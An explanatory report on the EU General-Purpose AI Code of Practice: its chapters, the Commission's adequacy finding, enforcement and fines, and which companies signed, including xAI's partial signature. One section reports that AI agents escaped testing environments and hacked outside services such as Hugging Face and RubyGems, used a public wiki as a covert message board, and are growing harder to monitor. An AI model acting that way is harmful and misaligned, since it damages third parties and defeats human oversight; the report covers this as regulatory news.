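# Which AI companies signed the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and which refused

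## What the code asks, how it was approved and what signing changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that AI companies can follow to show they meet the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and go into many different products. The rules come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and apply to providers, the companies that develop models and place them on the EU market. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025.

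Most large Western developers have signed the whole code. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed one of the code's three chapters, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. Signing changes how a company proves its compliance with the Act to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models.

### The duties that apply with or without a signature

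The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established" in the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces this wording.

Under Article 53, every provider has four duties. It must draw up technical documentation of the model, covering how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give this to the authorities on request. It must give downstream developers, the companies that build the model into their own products, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties,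 unless the model carries systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. According to *Article 55*, activeMind.legal's reprint of the provision, providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail or cause harm. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

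The Act leaves much of this language open. It does not specify how much testing is enough or how many days "undue delay" allows, and the code supplies working answers.

### Three chapters and twelve commitments

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Ten of its twelve commitments are in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to the few companies whose models are classed as posing systemic risk.

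| Duty in the AI Act | Who carries it | Chapter of the code | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and information for downstream developers (Article 53) | Every provider, with an exception for open-source models | Transparency | 1 |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | Every provider | Copyright | 1 |
| Summary of training content (Article 53) | Every provider | None: the AI Office issues a separate template | None |
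| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity (Article 55) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Safety and Security | 10 |

The Transparency chapter provides a standard Model Documentation Form for meeting the documentation duty. The form separates information meant for downstream developers from information that the AI Office or national authorities may request. Signatories keep earlier versions for at least ten years after the model reaches the market, according to a guide to the code by the compliance-software company Dastra. National authorities must send requests through the AI Office and state their legal basis and purpose.

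The code contains five copyright measures, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025). Signatories must write and follow a copyright policy. Their web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, may take only lawfully accessible content, so they may not bypass paywalls. The crawlers must also obey machine-readable opt-outs, such as a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a website that crawlers should not access. Finally, signatories must have safeguards against output that infringes copyright and a contact point where rightsholders can complain.

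Under the Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to a process for managing systemic risk. A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it will do this across its models. For each model, it then identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. The signatory puts safety measures in place, secures the model against theft and, before release, sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The remaining commitments cover responsibility inside the company, serious incidents and record-keeping.

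The code is much more specific than the Act on incident reporting. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", while the code sets deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health. The code is looser on the central question of how much risk is acceptable, because each signatory sets its own criteria and has to justify them.

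In its questions and answers on the final text, the European Commission says the code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet the ones they already have. That is formally correct, since nobody has to sign. It is harder to tell whether a two-day deadline only spells out what the Act requires or adds to it, and Meta gave this kind of addition to the Act as a reason for refusing.

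### The adequacy assessment of 1 August 2025

A voluntary code helps a company only if the regulator accepts it as evidence. Article 56 of the Act, in the version in force in 2025, therefore required the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether the code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and to publish the result. The Board consists of member state representatives and advises on the Act. Article 56 also calls for codes with clear objectives, concrete commitments or measures, regular reporting by participants and, "as appropriate", key performance indicators.

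The Commission concluded in Opinion C(2025) 5361 that the code "adequately covers the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55" and meets the aims of Article 56. It issued the Opinion on 1 August 2025, three weeks after the code came out and one day before the duties began to apply. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* summarises the grounds as clear objectives, a fit with the legal framework, and practical tools such as the documentation form and the appendices on types of risk. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* describes how the Opinion also matched parts of the code to particular provisions, such as the incident-reporting commitment to Article 55(1)(c) and the cybersecurity commitment to Article 55(1)(d).

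The AI Board reached the same conclusion in its own document, which the European Commission lists with the Opinion on its page about the Board.

The AI Office had little time to reject the code. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, and the drafters finished ten weeks late. If the AI Office had found the code inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself, but that would have taken time, and providers would have entered August with binding duties and no agreed way to show that they met them.

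The Opinion also recorded reservations. The code contains no formal key performance indicators, so there is no common measure of how well signatories comply, and the AI Office has to judge from what each company reports. The Commission found the reporting commitments sufficient for now, above all those on systemic risk. Dastra's guide says the code has "proportional key performance indicators" for smaller firms, but the Opinion is the better authority on this. The Commission also said that following the Copyright chapter does not replace compliance with EU copyright law, so a publisher can still sue a signatory under that law. The AI Office is to review the code at least every two years, with the first review no later than the summer of 2027, and the Commission can reassess the code's adequacy.

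### What adequacy does not do

The finding means the AI Office will accept the code as a way to demonstrate compliance. It does not make the code law or establish that any particular signatory complies.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories get "more legal certainty" than companies that use other methods. The law firm Crowell & Moring, however, advised clients in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that the code "does not provide legal certainty", because adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Both can be right, because a signatory knows in advance which measures the AI Office will look at but has no guarantee that the office will be satisfied with how it carried them out.

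European standards bodies write harmonised technical standards at the Commission's request, and these offer providers firmer protection than the code. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that complies with a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers, so the regulator must assume the provider complies unless it can show otherwise. The code carries no such presumption, and under Article 53 providers may rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published.

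The original Article 56 also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure that a committee of member states votes on. This would have gone further than an adequacy finding by giving the code "general validity within the Union". In August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion instead.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, has since removed that option by replacing Article 56(6) with a version that no longer mentions approval by implementing act. The Commission now also makes the assessment alone, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", whereas the AI Office and the Board previously shared the task. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before enforcement began.

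Articles 53 and 55 still refer to providers who do not adhere to an "approved code of practice", although Article 56 no longer contains a procedure for approving one. In practice, the Commission has treated the adequacy finding as sufficient from the start.

### How a company signs, opts out or withdraws

The European Commission explains how to sign in a separate set of questions and answers. Any provider of a general-purpose AI model can sign, as can a company that expects to become one. Someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, completes a form and emails it to the AI Office. The Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025 but set no deadline, so companies that did not sign by then still can. It publishes the names of signatories that agree to be listed, which makes a missing name weak evidence of a refusal unless the company has explained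 its absence.

New signatories do not have to implement every measure on the day they sign. The AI Office accepts that some measures take time, such as the cybersecurity work in the Safety and Security chapter. It will "not necessarily" treat an early gap as a broken commitment, and will assume good faith and offer to help. The Commission justified this leniency by saying that the code had only recently been published, a reason that is now weaker for companies that signed in the summer of 2025.

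Companies can sign only some of the chapters. A company that skips a chapter loses the benefit of the code for the obligations that chapter covers and has to prove compliance with them by other means, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. A provider with no systemic-risk models loses nothing by skipping the Safety and Security chapter, since Article 55 does not apply to that provider. It may still sign the chapter voluntarily if it specifies which of its models the measures will cover.

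If a company signs, the Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether the company follows the code. Signatories also have a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which works towards consistent application of the code.

A signatory can withdraw at any time, though it would then have to explain to the AI Office what it was doing instead of following the code. The Commission cannot tighten the terms for a company that has already signed. When the text changes, the Commission shares the new version with signatories and invites them to sign again.

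News reports sometimes mention the separate Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which has a much longer list of names than the General-Purpose AI Code. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) refers to it as a voluntary code on the Act's transparency requirements, which concern the labelling of AI-generated content, and gives a figure of more than 180 organisations.

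### Proving compliance without the code

A provider may lawfully decline to sign, but it has the same duties and must show what the Act calls "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The company itself has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the code and explains the differences.

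The Commission's suggestion of a gap analysis gives the code influence over companies that rejected it. The analysis is only an example, so a provider could in principle argue directly from the text of Articles 53 and 55. But the officials assessing that argument will know the code well, and a company that departs from it should expect to be asked why.

The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers, and more requests for access to their models for evaluation. Both could come at any point in a model's life, and the AI Office will typically want more detail, including about later modifications. The Commission says this is because it knows less about how these companies comply. The warning describes how the AI Office intends to work, but the Act gives the office the same investigative powers over signatories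 and non-signatories.

### Enforcement dates and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the AI Office could advise and ask, but it could not compel or punish. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but companies can already face enforcement over newer ones.

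The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model through direct access to it, and require a provider to fix a breach. In serious cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. However, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit has only 36 staff. The Omnibus requires that the AI Office receive "adequate resources", but it also gives the office sole charge of many AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model. Because the unit is so small, whether non-signatories face the threatened closer scrutiny depends heavily on where the office chooses to spend its time.

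The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act's duties, ignoring a request for information, answering one misleadingly or refusing access to a model. Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account any commitments the provider made in a code of practice when it sets the amount, but the Act does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. A signatory that kept its commitments would presumably ask for a lower fine, and the Commission might impose a higher one on a signatory that broke them.

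## The companies that signed the whole code

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published a first list of 26 companies that had signed the whole code. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI of France and the German start-up Aleph Alpha, as Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.

The European Commission's list has since shrunk from the 26 original companies on 4 August 2025 to 21 on 9 September 2026. The table compares the two versions. Both mention xAI separately because it signed only one chapter.

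| Companies | August 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow, Writer | Listed | Listed |
| Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Re-AuditIA, Virtuo Turing | Listed | Not listed |
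| AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA | Not listed | Listed |
| Total | 26 | 21 |

None of the large developers has left. Three companies joined, including Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image generators, and LINAGORA, a French open-source software company. The eight that disappeared from the list are all little-known firms.

The names disappeared between February and August 2026. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an edition of a newsletter on EU digital rules, counted 29 signatories on 3 February. That matches an intermediate version of the European Commission's list, which has 28 companies plus xAI. That version lists "re-inventa" in place of Re-AuditIA, which may have changed its name. By 1 August 2026, the day before enforcement began, the Commission had cut the list to 21.

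The Commission does not explain the cut on its page. The eight firms may have withdrawn, or they may have asked the Commission not to list them. The Commission may also have concluded that some of them do not provide a general-purpose AI model. The timing would fit the Commission tidying up the list before enforcement, but that is a guess.

Many signatories are small firms with no systemic-risk models. These firms can leave out the Safety and Security chapter and take on two commitments, while OpenAI takes on all twelve. The list of signatories does not show this difference, so the number of names is a poor measure of how much the code covers.

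### Why the large developers signed

Mistral and OpenAI were the first to commit to the code. Both had done so before Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025 that it would sign, according to MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act's code of practice for AI models* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board had not yet finished assessing the code, so all three companies committed before they could be sure the regulator would accept it as evidence of compliance.

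Mistral signed the code even though it had asked for the AI Act to be delayed. A company can want a law postponed and still want a straightforward way to comply if lawmakers refuse.

Anthropic clearly supported the code's content, writing that it "advances the principles of transparency, safety and accountability", which the company said it had long championed. It argued that flexible safety standards can preserve innovation, and cited an estimate that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s. Its optimism depended on the EU implementing the Act and the code thoughtfully. Supporting the code may also have been easy for Anthropic, because a company that already works roughly as the code describes has little to change, while its competitors may have more.

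PPC Land (2025) reported that when Anthropic made its announcement, Microsoft had only indicated that it would probably sign. Microsoft's vice-president for European government affairs later wrote on LinkedIn that the company was signing to build further trust in its AI models, and called the Act a complex regulation that "would benefit from simplification", according to the news site TechInformed, which quotes the post. Her reason has more to do with customers than with the code's merits, because Microsoft sells AI to businesses, and those that have to comply with the Act themselves have good cause to prefer a supplier that has signed.

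Amazon is on both lists, but its signature alone does not show whether it agrees with the code or simply prefers the easier way to prove compliance.

The European Commission (2025) strengthened that second motive by promising signatories "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden" when it invited companies to sign. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. He also reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused without breaking any law. But these incentives make a signature weak evidence that a company likes the code.

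### Google's objections

Google signed the code but publicly objected to it. It announced its decision on 30 July 2025 in a blog post by Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company, Alphabet. Walker wrote that the final text came closer than earlier versions to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals, but he remained concerned that the Act and the code would slow the development and deployment of AI in Europe.

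TechInformed quotes Walker as objecting to "departures from EU copyright law", to steps that slow approvals, and to requirements that expose trade secrets. He wrote that any of these could discourage the development and deployment of models in Europe and harm the region's competitiveness.

That sentence does not tie the complaints to particular measures, but there are likely candidates for each:

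- **Copyright.** A company could argue that EU copyright law itself does not require the code's output safeguards or its contact point for complaints.
- **Slower approvals.** The release of a model does not depend on the AI Office's approval, but preparing the Model Report takes time, and so does any internal sign-off that depends on it.
- **Trade secrets.** The Model Report and the documentation form both contain technical details that competitors would like to see.

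Google signed the code without opting out of any measure, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). It said it hoped the code would promote Europeans' access to "secure, first-rate AI tools", as Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reported.

xAI and Meta made similar complaints and decided differently, so dislike of the text cannot explain on its own who signed. Google may have judged that working out its own way to prove compliance would be worse than following a code it disliked in places.

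### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories can also get regular access to the regulator by joining the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office set up in February 2026. Most have joined, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026).

Members discuss how to apply the code's commitments and how new research affects those commitments. They can comment on draft guidance, although the AI Office still has to hold its formal public consultations. The office can also use the meetings to tell members what it expects of them. It must call at least one meeting a year and has promised to publish a summary of each, leaving out commercially confidential material. The Commission modelled the arrangement on the taskforce for its code on disinformation.

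The taskforce has met much more often than the minimum. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarises its fourth meeting, held on 17 July 2026. The AI Office explained how providers can check their pre-release risk assessments by studying how people use a model after release. It also went through the copyright measure on web crawlers, which requires signatories to publish information that lets rightsholders see which crawlers collect training data and whether those crawlers obey robots.txt.

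The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which some companies may want in their safety frameworks. These clauses apply when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system and the company considers advancing its own model's capabilities in response. The AI Office said members should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

A permissive marginal-risk clause could let a company loosen its criteria for acceptable risk whenever a rival did, and the AI Office has signalled that it would object. Taskforce members heard this directly and could ask questions, while everyone else has to rely on a short summary. The arrangement is also bad for the public, because the regulator and the companies it supervises are working out what the code means in meetings that outsiders cannot attend.

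### The first requests for information

The formal requests of 24 August 2026 offer an early test of whether signatories really face fewer demands than other companies.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models received one set of questions about safety and security. The Commission asked how they protect their models, physically and digitally, against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the way their models are used after release.

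The other set concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

She did not name any recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. The public list has 22 names, including xAI, so at least nine of the companies that received copyright questions are not on it. Some of the other recipients may well be signatories.

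Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a Commission spokesman similarly said that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

This partly supports the promise of lighter supervision. Companies that cooperated early were less likely to receive a formal request, and signing gives a company an obvious way to cooperate. But the Commission described its choice in terms of dialogue and missing documents, not signatures. A signatory could therefore have received a request if it never published its training summary, and a company that refused the code might have avoided one by answering the Commission's emails.

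The AI Office titled the requests it did send "Simple request for information", but they were not so simple, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. He infers from the questions that it now expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the AI Office is measuring all providers against the code, and signatories have an advantage because they have already agreed to it. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine, according to Euractiv.

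### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the full code, have since faced pointed questions about incidents involving their AI systems. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Separately, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) describes both cases.

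The Commission's tone had hardened by 11 September, when its spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not say at the time whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing a recent model from each company.

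By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The European Commission records that the independent experts who advise it on the Act held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control. Constantin, citing Euronews, adds that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

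In November, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these requests.

Both companies therefore faced close scrutiny after a serious incident, even though they had signed. This does not break the Commission's promise to signatories, because its questions were largely about the same topics as the commitments in the Safety and Security chapter. Nobody can yet tell whether the Commission would have treated a non-signatory more harshly after a similar incident.

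Just before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the code, as Daws (2026) reported on 31 July in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. Such an account can show that a company has procedures, but not that they work. In September, outside researchers revealed that in May, more than two months before OpenAI published its account, the company's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

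It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its reporting commitment in another incident. On 5 September the company confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. According to press reports that Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leadership had known about the matter for weeks. If the incident counted as serious, a report in September could therefore have missed the code's deadlines. The Commission's spokesman declined to say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot check whether it was on time.

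By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a breach by any signatory or a fine. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has made a start by opening channels for whistleblowers, for complaints and for reports from downstream developers.

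It is unclear whether the hacks could lead to a finding of breach. Constantin reports that lawyers argue the Act's exemption for research covers the testing of models. If they are right, the signatories' commitment to analyse loss of control before release goes further than the Act requires, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act.

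## xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter

xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter, two days before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. In a short post on X, the social media platform that belongs to the same group, it wrote that it "supports AI safety". It said other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an over-reach, as Shah reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The company did not name a particular requirement, and it did not immediately answer when Reuters asked whether it would sign the other two chapters.

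Earlier that month, xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI was therefore promising the EU a much more thorough safety process than it had just shown the public.

### What xAI accepted

xAI chose the longest and most demanding of the three chapters. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that its measures go "far beyond current industry practices". The chapter's ten commitments, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, run roughly in the order in which a company would carry them out.

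The company must first write a Safety and Security Framework, at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days and reviews the framework at least once a year. The framework must include an estimate of when the company's models will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far.

Next, the company identifies and analyses the systemic risks of each model. Besides the four compulsory risks, it looks for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm. It tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and keeps monitoring the model after release. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model is about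 as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed the process.

The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it may release the model only if they are. For each compulsory risk, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something. CSET points out that a company cannot simply relax its tiers before a launch if it has set them in advance.

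One commitment requires safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, to hold up against people who try to get around them. Another requires security measures that protect the model from theft by insiders and outside groups. The code describes an outside group as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. A model less capable than one anybody can download is exempt from the security commitment.

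The company explains its decision to the AI Office in the Model Report. It has to include the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, its test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

Someone at the company must oversee, manage and monitor systemic risk, and check that the whole process works. One way to comply is to give the monitoring to an executive who does not run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for dividing these jobs.

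The last two commitments cover incidents and records. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death, and must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. It must also keep detailed documentation of the model for ten years. It has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticised this limit because it leaves the public with little to scrutinise.

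### What xAI left out

The Transparency chapter has one commitment with three measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. Signatories document each model and keep the documentation current. They publish contact details so the AI Office and downstream developers can request information, and they normally answer downstream developers within 14 days. They protect the records from accidental changes.

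The Model Documentation Form begins with the provider's legal name, the model's name and evidence that the model is authentic, according to Dastra's *Model Documentation Form*. Under the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, providers should give downstream developers the items meant for them without being asked, but the AI Office must request its own. Even full signatories can record the same information in another format, so xAI could have signed the Transparency chapter without using the form.

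The Copyright chapter asks for more changes to how a company works. It contains five measures, which the Future of Life Institute reprints. The company must keep its copyright policy in a single document and make particular people responsible for it. Its crawlers must respect paywalls and skip websites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. They must also obey robots.txt and other widely adopted opt-outs, and rightsholders must be able to get automatic notice when the company changes the information it publishes about its crawlers. The company must build safeguards against infringing output, prohibit infringing uses in its terms, and deal with rightsholders' complaints within a reasonable time.

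### One release: Grok 4.6

xAI put Grok 4.6 on the EU market on 12 August 2026, ten days after enforcement began. The date comes from SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which xAI published under its new name and updated to cover Grok 4.6, a further-trained version of Grok 4.5. CSET placed the much older Grok 3 among the models with systemic risk, so Grok 4.6 almost certainly carries the Article 55 duties too.

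| Duty for Grok 4.6 | Can xAI point to the code? | What xAI has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risk | Yes | It followed its framework and sent a Model Report |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | It met the code's deadlines |
| Protect the model with adequate cybersecurity | Yes | Its defences meet the security goal it set |
| Document the model and inform downstream developers | No | Its own records and procedures give them what the Act requires |
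| Adopt a copyright policy | No | Its own policy ensures compliance with EU copyright law, including opt-outs |
| Publish a summary of training content | No, because the code does not cover this duty | It filled in the AI Office's template properly |

The training summary shows part of xAI's alternative means of complying on copyright. To avoid pirated material, SpaceXAI uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious markets "as a signal" when it decides which websites to exclude. The code requires signatories to exclude sites that European authorities have identified. The American list could miss a site that only a European court has ruled against, and treating the list as a signal leaves xAI free to use a listed site anyway. xAI would have to explain to the AI Office why this approach satisfies EU law.

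xAI also says it respects instructions not to use web content for training, and that it does not train on the posts of X users who have opted out. It does not specify which instructions its crawler recognises. A publisher who reads the summary cannot tell whether a robots.txt file is enough.

The summary has another weakness, unrelated to the opt-out. The AI Office's template requires every provider to list the websites from which it took the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. xAI names X but otherwise gives only categories, such as educational repositories and government resources. This appears to fall short of the template, and signing the Copyright chapter would not have changed that. Other developers have similar problems. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* assessed 80 summaries and found vague and incomplete information.

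### What the opt-out can gain

xAI complained about the Act as well as the code, but opting out of two chapters only frees it from the code. The Act's documentation and copyright duties still apply, so what xAI gains is the freedom to choose how to meet them.

That freedom matters most for copyright. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting opt-outs. It does not mention a complaints procedure or automatic notices about crawlers, so xAI can reasonably say those measures go beyond the law. The case against the output safeguards is weaker, because a model that reproduces protected works may itself infringe copyright, and a compliance policy that ignored this would have an obvious gap. Still, signing would have given xAI extra work without protecting it from lawsuits by rightsholders.

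The case for skipping the Transparency chapter is weak. The Act already determines most of what a provider must document, and the Safety and Security chapter also requires xAI to describe its models' architecture, training methods and data. xAI mainly avoids a 14-day deadline for answering its own customers, and that deadline does not seem "profoundly detrimental to innovation".

Fear of disclosure may explain the decision better. xAI has sued to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data from 1 January 2026. It argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its right to free speech (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). But opting out of the EU code's Transparency chapter does little to protect xAI's secrets, because the documentation in that chapter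 is largely confidential and the public summary of training data is compulsory for everyone.

xAI can choose how to comply with the transparency and copyright rules, but it has to explain its measures to the AI Office and may face more requests for information. If it does the gap analysis the Commission suggests, it will have to study the chapters it rejected line by line. It also runs a greater risk of learning, only after releasing a model, that the AI Office considers its copyright policy inadequate. When xAI's parent company, SpaceX, filed to go public, it named the EU AI Act as a regulatory risk for xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

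xAI accepted the most demanding chapter although it was worried about burdens on innovation. One likely reason is that the Act's safety duties are especially vague, so a code that spells them out is more useful there. The choice also fits public warnings by xAI's founder, Elon Musk, who has called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

### What xAI has published since signing

xAI's published safety framework has moved much closer to the code. The version that xAI (2025) issued in December 2025 says it complies with California's law on frontier AI. The current one, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026 and cites the EU chapter in its footnotes. It covers the same four risks and repeats the chapter's steps for analysing them, often almost word for word.

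xAI's published framework copies the chapter's steps but lacks detail in places. xAI refers to risk tiers without defining them and promises to report incidents "within the required deadlines" without giving any. It mentions "risk owners" but does not say who monitors or checks their work. The unredacted version for the AI Office may contain these details, so their absence from the published one does not prove a breach.

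In its framework, xAI promises a full risk assessment "at least once a year", while the code requires one before each model goes on the market, although companies can reuse earlier work that still applies. xAI also says in the framework that it evaluates models before releasing them to the public. Its security aims exceed the code's minimum because they include protection against state-sponsored attackers.

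xAI has also started to publish safety reports with its models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers misuse, loss of control and dangerous capabilities in weapons, hacking and manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) bears the date 14 July, the day the model went on the EU market. This is a clear improvement on Grok 4, but the code may not be the only cause, because xAI also had California's law to comply with. The public cards are separate from the Model Reports, and it is not publicly known what xAI has sent to the AI Office.

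xAI was slower with the duties it chose to meet without the code. Its first training summary under the Act was the one for Grok 4.5, according to Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. xAI dated it 8 July 2026, more than eleven months after the duty took effect. If xAI put Grok 4.20 on the EU market as a new model that spring, it should have published a summary then.

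xAI's original *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) said only that the company respected opt-out signals, with X users as an example. The August update added the paragraph on web content and the American piracy list. By then the Commission could fine providers, which may have encouraged xAI to say more. xAI does not appear to have published a gap analysis or any other full explanation of its alternative means, and the Commission has not said publicly whether it accepts them.

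### SpaceXAI's signature and the taskforce

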